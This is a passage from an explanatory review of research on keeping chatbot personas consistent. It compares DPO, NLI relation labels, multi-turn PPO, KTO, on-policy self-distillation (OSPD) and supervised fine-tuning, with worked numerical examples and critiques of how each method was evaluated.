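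Suppose the lists are (3, 1) for "blonde", (3, −1) for "brown" and (1, 3) for "white", where the second number stands for lightness. A context of (2.22, 0.84) then gives the starting probabilities in the table below. The difference between "blonde" and "brown" is (0, 2), so a DPO step changes the context only in its lightness. Adding (0, 1) to the context has this effect:

| Colour | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
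|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde (preferred) | 80% | +1 | 67% |
| Brown (rejected) | 15% | −1 | 2% |
| White | 5% | +3 | 31% |

This is a success by DPO's measure, because "blonde" is now 39 times as likely as "brown", up from about 5 times. But the chance of a contradictory colour has risen from 20% to 33%. These invented numbers show how a chatbot could learn to replace one contradiction with another, though training on many different pairs would correct some of the error.

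The same problem appeared in a realistic setting when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Their theory and experiments both indicate that the risk is highest when the model represents the two replies in a pair similarly. They developed a score for this similarity, and removing the pairs with the most similar replies prevented the fall in refusals. This worked better than the more common remedy of adding a likelihood loss on the preferred reply.

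For persona training, "My hair is blonde" and "My hair is brown" are an ideal pair in one respect, because they differ only in the contradiction. But such similar replies also carry the greatest risk of displacement. Pairs with very different wording are safer, but the model can tell those replies apart in many ways besides the contradiction.

### Teaching the relation between persona and reply

*MoCoRP*, from December 2025, starts from a different explanation, which is that persona datasets don't indicate which persona sentence a reply expresses. To supply that information, the paper trains an NLI model on Dialogue NLI and uses it to label the relation between every recorded reply and every sentence in the speaker's persona.

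Their chatbot, based on the language model BART, learned to predict these relations before writing a reply. In effect, it estimated which persona sentences the reply should express, and a summary of these predictions guided the reply. The chatbot still learned to write through the likelihood loss, with no penalty on the words of contradictory replies.

The main measure was the C score, which adds 1 for each persona sentence that a reply entails and subtracts 1 for each that it contradicts. On ConvAI2, it rose from 15.04 for ordinary BART to 16.06 for the best version. The full method also trains the model on Dialogue NLI pairs to tell entailing sentences from neutral and contradictory ones. A version without this training scored 16.00, so nearly all of the gain came from labels on the recorded replies.

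This is fairly good evidence that a chatbot can use its persona slightly better without training on contradictions. It is weak evidence about consistency, because the C score can rise when entailments increase, even if contradictions don't fall. There was also little room for improvement. When GPT-4o rated how well 100 replies used the persona, on a scale from 0 to 1, BART scored 0.47, the new chatbot 0.49 and the human replies 0.46.

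The researchers then adapted the method to larger models. One model wrote a draft, the NLI model labelled its relation to each persona sentence, and a second model wrote the final reply with these labels in its prompt. They tested this with and without DPO, using randomly chosen lines from other conversations as the rejected replies. The C scores were:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | With relation labels | With DPO | With both |
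|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 18.83 | 18.95 | 21.20 | 20.70 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 17.36 | 17.47 | 18.57 | 18.62 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 16.46 | 16.57 | 17.35 | 17.78 |

DPO added 0.9 to 2.4 points, while the relation labels alone added only about 0.1. For large models, training against bad replies therefore helped much more than describing the relation, even though most of the rejected replies were probably just off topic. Those replies came from people with other personas, so DPO may have taught the models to connect replies with the right persona. The gains don't show that the models needed to see contradictions.

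Qwen2 had the highest C scores, although it was by far the smallest of the three models and its replies shared the fewest words with the human replies. The C score may therefore mostly measure how often a chatbot mentions its persona.

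## Training on the model's own conversations, 2025 to 2026

The preference pairs that researchers made for DPO mostly start from recorded conversations, even when the model writes the replies. In use, a chatbot has to continue from its own earlier lines, including its mistakes. A model that has only continued other speakers' lines gets no practice at this, a mismatch known as exposure bias. This mismatch is a rival explanation for inconsistency, because once a chatbot's false statement about itself is part of the conversation, the chatbot may build on it instead of returning to its persona.

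*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes persona drift, the gradual loss of an assigned persona over a long conversation, to exposure bias. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how one error can lead to others. One chatbot played Deborah, a community liaison in West Virginia, and another played Emilia, who lived near Duluth. Emilia claimed Deborah's job, saying that "as a community liaison" she found solace in the parks and trails of the Duluth area. Deborah then repeated the whole sentence, which put her in the wrong state, and did so again in each of her next two lines. Both chatbots were given their personas only through prompts, so this kind of error can occur without fine-tuning on persona dialogue.

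### How mistakes add up

Suppose a chatbot contradicts its persona in 2% of its turns as long as it has made no mistake so far, and in 30% of its turns after the first mistake. Call these rates *ε* and *q*. The chance of reaching turn *t* without a mistake is (1 − *ε*)^(*t*−1). Adding up the chance of a contradiction at each of *T* turns gives the expected number:

$$E = qT - (q-\epsilon)\,\frac{1-(1-\epsilon)^T}{\epsilon}$$

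The table compares this with a chatbot whose rate stays at 2% whatever it has said before:

| Turns | Contradictions at a constant 2% | Contradictions if the first mistake raises the rate to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 8.2 |

With compounding, a conversation six times as long has almost 19 times as many contradictions. Xu and colleagues cite a 2011 result that total error can grow with the square of the length. The formula gives the same result when mistakes are rare and one mistake ruins every later turn (*q* = 1), since *E* is then about *εT*²/2. Setting *q* = 1 is pessimistic for a persona chatbot, which still has its persona in the prompt at every turn and can recover.

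Exposure bias also can't explain every contradiction. The chatbot that played a writer with two cats denied having pets in its first reply. In the Dialogue NLI ranking test, the chatbots often ranked contradictions first even though they had no earlier mistakes of their own to build on.

### Rewards for the model's own lines

Abdulhai and colleagues wanted chatbots that could stand in for people when developers train or test other AI systems, such as an AI therapist. Existing models did this badly, and a simulated patient with depression might become cheerful after a few turns. The researchers studied three roles: a patient talking to a therapist, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a stranger getting to know someone, as in PersonaChat. A second chatbot always played the other speaker.

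They measured consistency in three ways, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the judge:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a speaker's lines that fit the persona.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that don't conflict with anything the speaker said earlier.
- Q&A consistency comes from multiple-choice questions about the persona, which the chatbot answers at different points in the conversation. It is the share of answers that match the persona.

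In open-ended conversation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.992 for line-to-line consistency but only 0.619 for prompt-to-line consistency. It had often invented a character different from the one in its prompt and then kept to it.

The researchers trained this smaller Llama with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common on-policy method. The model holds whole conversations, the judge rewards each of its lines for prompt-to-line consistency, and the updated model then holds new conversations. PPO compares each reward with a second network's prediction and limits how much one update can change the model. In simplified form, if the predicted reward is 0.7, a consistent line with a reward of 1 counts as +0.3 and a contradictory line with a reward of 0 counts as −0.7. PPO therefore trains the model on its own conversations and penalises its contradictions.

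They compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning on conversations from three prompted models, one of which was the small Llama itself. They also tried Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an offline method that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each reply, not a preference pair. The judge's scores supplied the labels. Both PPO and KTO started from the fine-tuned model. The prompt-to-line scores were:

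| Task | Prompt only | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

PPO's scores were higher than the prompted model's by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. Errors fell by a larger proportion, with the share of inconsistent lines dropping from 38.1% to 1.9% in open-ended conversation, from 17.6% to 0.6% for the student and from 34.3% to 9.6% for the patient.

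But supervised fine-tuning did as well as PPO in open-ended conversation, the task closest to PersonaChat. Most of the fine-tuning lines probably came from the other two models, so learning from other speakers does not always leave a chatbot inconsistent. One of those models, Mistral-7B, had scored 0.955 on this task, and training on its lines may have made the small Llama more consistent.

The training data could also explain why supervised fine-tuning failed on the patient task. About 27% of the patient lines were inconsistent, averaged over the three models that produced the conversations, and supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate those lines along with the good ones. A model fine-tuned only on lines the judge had accepted would have been a stronger baseline to compare with PPO.

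The results for different lengths give mixed support to exposure bias. For the patient, consistency changed as follows between conversations of 10 and 60 lines:

| Training | 10 lines | 60 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.738 | 0.571 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.673 | 0.523 |
| KTO | 0.580 | 0.170 |
| PPO | 0.953 | 0.877 |

PPO clearly reduced drift. But the fine-tuned model's score fell by about as much as the prompted model's, whereas supervised fine-tuning should have made drift worse if learning from other speakers' lines were the main cause. In open-ended conversation, the fine-tuned model scored about 0.98 at both lengths, and the prompted model improved from 0.488 to 0.714.

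### What the KTO result says about penalties

Although KTO trains on undesirable replies, the resulting model scored below the fine-tuned model it started from on all three tasks, and below the original prompted model on two. KTO should have helped if chatbots were inconsistent only because nothing penalised their contradictions. In this experiment, penalising a fixed set of replies was evidently not enough.

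One plausible reason is that the fixed replies did not cover the mistakes the model made after training changed it. Making one contradiction less likely can also make another more likely, as happened with DPO. PPO can correct this because the new contradiction appears in the next round of conversations and gets a low reward.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy training, though, because PPO and KTO also differ in their loss functions, and KTO reduced the judge's scores to 0 or 1. KTO may also have been badly tuned, since it scored only 0.339 from the same judge whose labels it was trained on. The result is good evidence that negative examples don't guarantee consistency, but weaker evidence that offline penalties can't work, since Shea and Yu's offline method reduced the preference for contradictions by about a third.

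### How far to trust the judge

PPO also had an advantage in the test, because its training reward was the same score, from the same judge, that the test used. The researchers tested the trained models on ten personas from their existing collection, so the results don't show how well the training works for new characters.

The judge read each line without the rest of the conversation, so it could miss errors that built on earlier ones, which matter for exposure bias. One chatbot's persona, Ethan, came from Wisconsin and worked for a brewery. The chatbot said it came from the Pacific Northwest and worked for a search-and-rescue organisation, then described rescuing a hiker from a cliff. The judge marked both lines as contradictions but accepted the next line, about how Ethan had joined the organisation, because an interest in conservation fitted his persona.

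People also disagreed about what counts as consistent. The paper measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In the paper's text, kappa is 0.063 between human raters and 0.400 between the raters and the judge, but the tables give 0.303 and 0.552. In both versions, the raters agree only weakly with one another and more strongly with the judge.

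Some of the disagreement is understandable, since a realistic person can change. One simulated patient, a construction manager called Henry, hid his feelings behind jokes. After several questions from the therapist, he admitted he was afraid of not being the man he thought he was. The judge marked this as inconsistent with his reluctance to talk about emotions, but it could equally be a sign that the therapy was working. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes.

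In a check for side effects, the PPO model did about as well as the original on a general test of following instructions. GPT-4o-mini rated the PPO model's conversations 96% for coherence in the open-ended task and 90% in the student task, but only 50% in the patient task, where it rated adaptability at 40%. Without ratings for the original model, it is unclear whether PPO caused these low scores.

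### A model that teaches itself

Xu and colleagues avoided rewards. Their method, OSPD, is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions under better conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on characters from novels, each with a full profile of about 2,000 tokens and a summary of about 100. The model plays two parts. The student sees only the summary, and the teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, sees the full profile. Training repeats three steps:

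1. The student writes a reply, in a conversation that already contains its own earlier lines.
2. The teacher reads the same conversation and works out how likely each possible next token would be at every point in the student's reply.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If *p_S* and *p_T* are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, the loss is:

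$$L = \sum_k \left[(1-\alpha_k)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) + \alpha_k\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)\right]$$

The sum runs over the positions *k* in the reply. The weight *α_k* is low where the teacher is confident, for instance about a fact from the profile, and high where many words would do, as in a greeting. At confident positions, the loss is therefore mostly the first term, called the reverse KL divergence:

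$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v) \log \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

Here *v* stands for each token in the vocabulary. A token adds a lot to the sum if the student gives it a high probability and the teacher gives it a low one, so the loss penalises such tokens even though nobody has labelled them as contradictions.

For example, suppose the full profile mentions blonde hair and the reply so far is "My hair is". With invented probabilities, one training step of size 1 would change the student's scores as follows:

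| Colour | Student | Teacher | Change from reverse KL | Change from the other KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde | 20% | 90% | +0.57 | +0.70 |
| Brown | 40% | 5% | −0.29 | −0.35 |
| Black | 40% | 5% | −0.29 | −0.35 |

Both terms lower the scores of both wrong colours, whereas a DPO pair of "blonde" and "brown" left the score of "black" unchanged. The teacher can also keep the scores of good alternatives such as "golden" from falling, which the likelihood loss cannot do. OSPD's loss thus supplies a detailed penalty, so its success would be consistent with the missing-penalty explanation.

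OSPD still includes some ordinary training with the likelihood loss on existing character dialogues. Without it, a fluency score fell from 91.7 to 72.4 out of 100. Xu and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to discard conversations in which the student model had strayed too far from its character.

### What OSPD improved

The main test was CharacterBench, which scores role-playing from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues compared OSPD with several other methods, including their own version of Abdulhai and colleagues' PPO training. They gave every model only the brief summary in the main test, then repeated part of it with full profiles. A separate test scored consistency with the profile from 0 to 100 as conversations grew longer.

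| Training | Score with brief summary | Score with full profile | Consistency at 10 turns | Consistency at 60 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 3.81 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.00 | 4.23 | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 3.15 | – | – | – |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 3.39 | 4.35 | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| OSPD | 3.51 | 4.08 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

With brief summaries, OSPD had the best score and by far the least drift. Its lead over reinforcement learning is less certain, because Xu and colleagues trained each model only once and warn against reading much into small differences. Human raters comparing short conversations preferred OSPD in 62.8% of cases and supervised fine-tuning in 18.8%. When they compared OSPD with reinforcement learning, they preferred OSPD in 43.2% of cases and reinforcement learning in 28.4%.

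The best evidence for exposure bias comes from a version of OSPD that learned from existing conversations instead of the student's own. It scored 3.29, compared with 3.51 for the full method, the largest drop from removing any single part. Unlike the comparison between PPO and KTO, this one changes only whose conversations the model learns from. But supervised fine-tuning scored 3.00, so more than half of OSPD's advantage over it came from something else.

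That advantage probably comes from the brief summary. Supervised fine-tuning had trained the model to reply with a full profile, but in the test most of the profile was missing. OSPD had trained the model for this situation. When the models received full profiles, supervised fine-tuning scored higher than OSPD (4.23 to 4.08), and reinforcement learning scored highest (4.35).

This limits what we can learn from OSPD about chatbots trained on PersonaChat, which receive their whole persona both in training and in use. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, someone asked Sherlock Holmes about tobacco ash. The fine-tuned model gave a general answer, while the OSPD model mentioned Holmes's monograph on the subject, which isn't in his summary. That answer requires knowledge of the character beyond the summary, whereas a chatbot that says "brown" with "I am a blonde girl" in its prompt is contradicting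 a fact it was given.

The fall from 82 to 60 for supervised fine-tuning may also reflect missing knowledge as well as accumulated mistakes. The models had only the summary in that test too, and some of the questions were about details from the full profile.

### When fine-tuning reduces drift

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a persona more stable. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on transcripts of court hearings in Washington and meetings of a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. In each training example, the model had to produce the next line of the judge, board member or councillor it was imitating. They then had the fine-tuned models simulate whole meetings and compared them with the original models, which had only a detailed prompt.

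Drift was measured by training a classifier to recognise who was speaking and comparing its accuracy on the first and last tenth of each simulated meeting. Accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 with prompting and 0.080 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons.

This is fairly weak evidence. If fine-tuning made no difference, 12 or more successes out of 18 would happen about one time in eight. Results were mixed on a second measure, which was only whether a line could plausibly have come from the right person. Both measures also concern how recognisable a speaker is, so a councillor could score well on them while contradicting an earlier statement.

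Even so, the results don't fit a simple version of exposure bias, which predicts that errors build up after this kind of training. The fine-tuned models often became more recognisable as a meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that the start of a meeting was the unfamiliar part, since the training examples included earlier dialogue and the first simulated lines had almost none. Unlike in PersonaChat, each model also learned from many lines by the person it would play.

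*PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that supervised fine-tuning can work with well-chosen data. The researchers built personas from blog posts and had models act them out in simulated social scenes. Three language models scored the results on eight qualities, including behavioural coherence and accurate knowledge of the persona. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 1,228 replies from the 50 highest-scoring simulations, which came from various models, raised its average score in new scenes by about 22%. DPO on 665 pairs of better and worse replies brought the total gain to about 28%.

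Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating good replies, without rejected replies or on-policy training. The gain reflects more than consistency, because the eight qualities also include emotional expression and the richness of interactions. The same scoring system chose the training data and judged the results, which favours the trained models.

### Current models and the human level

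Larger models have far less trouble with simple personas. When Abdulhai and colleagues tested models without persona training in open-ended conversation, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.974 for prompt-to-line consistency and Qwen3-32B scored 0.989. When playing patients, the same models scored 0.639 and 0.459. Abdulhai and colleagues note that training for helpfulness tends to make models cheerful, which doesn't suit the role of someone with depression. This cause of drift would differ from exposure bias because the model returns to its usual manner instead of building on an earlier mistake.

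GPT-5.1 had the highest average score in *PersonaArena*, at 3.96, followed by GPT-4.1 at 3.95 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 3.90. Qwen3-8B scored 3.36 before fine-tuning. The top three are too close to rank with confidence because each test run used only ten personas. Newer models have since replaced them, so these scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

Chatbots can be more consistent than people on some measures. *EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with the human ones in PersonaChat. It defined consistency as a stable writing style that software can tell apart from other speakers' styles. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, scored higher on this than people did. The researchers treated the higher score as a flaw, because repetition alone can make a speaker easy to recognise.

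They therefore scored each system by how close it came to the human level, deducting points for being above or below it. Qwen3-30B had the best overall score, 0.951 out of 1, but no system matched people on everything. Qwen3-14B came closest to the human level of stylistic consistency but ranked ninth of ten for naturalness, which covered how well each line followed the last and how often speakers contradicted themselves or their personas.

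It makes sense to train a chatbot to mention its persona about as often as people do, since GOLD's chatbot had shown how tiresome constant reminders can be. Matching people makes less sense for contradictions, because under Bao and colleagues' scoring, a chatbot could lose points for contradicting its persona less often than the human speakers did, even though most users would prefer that chatbot.
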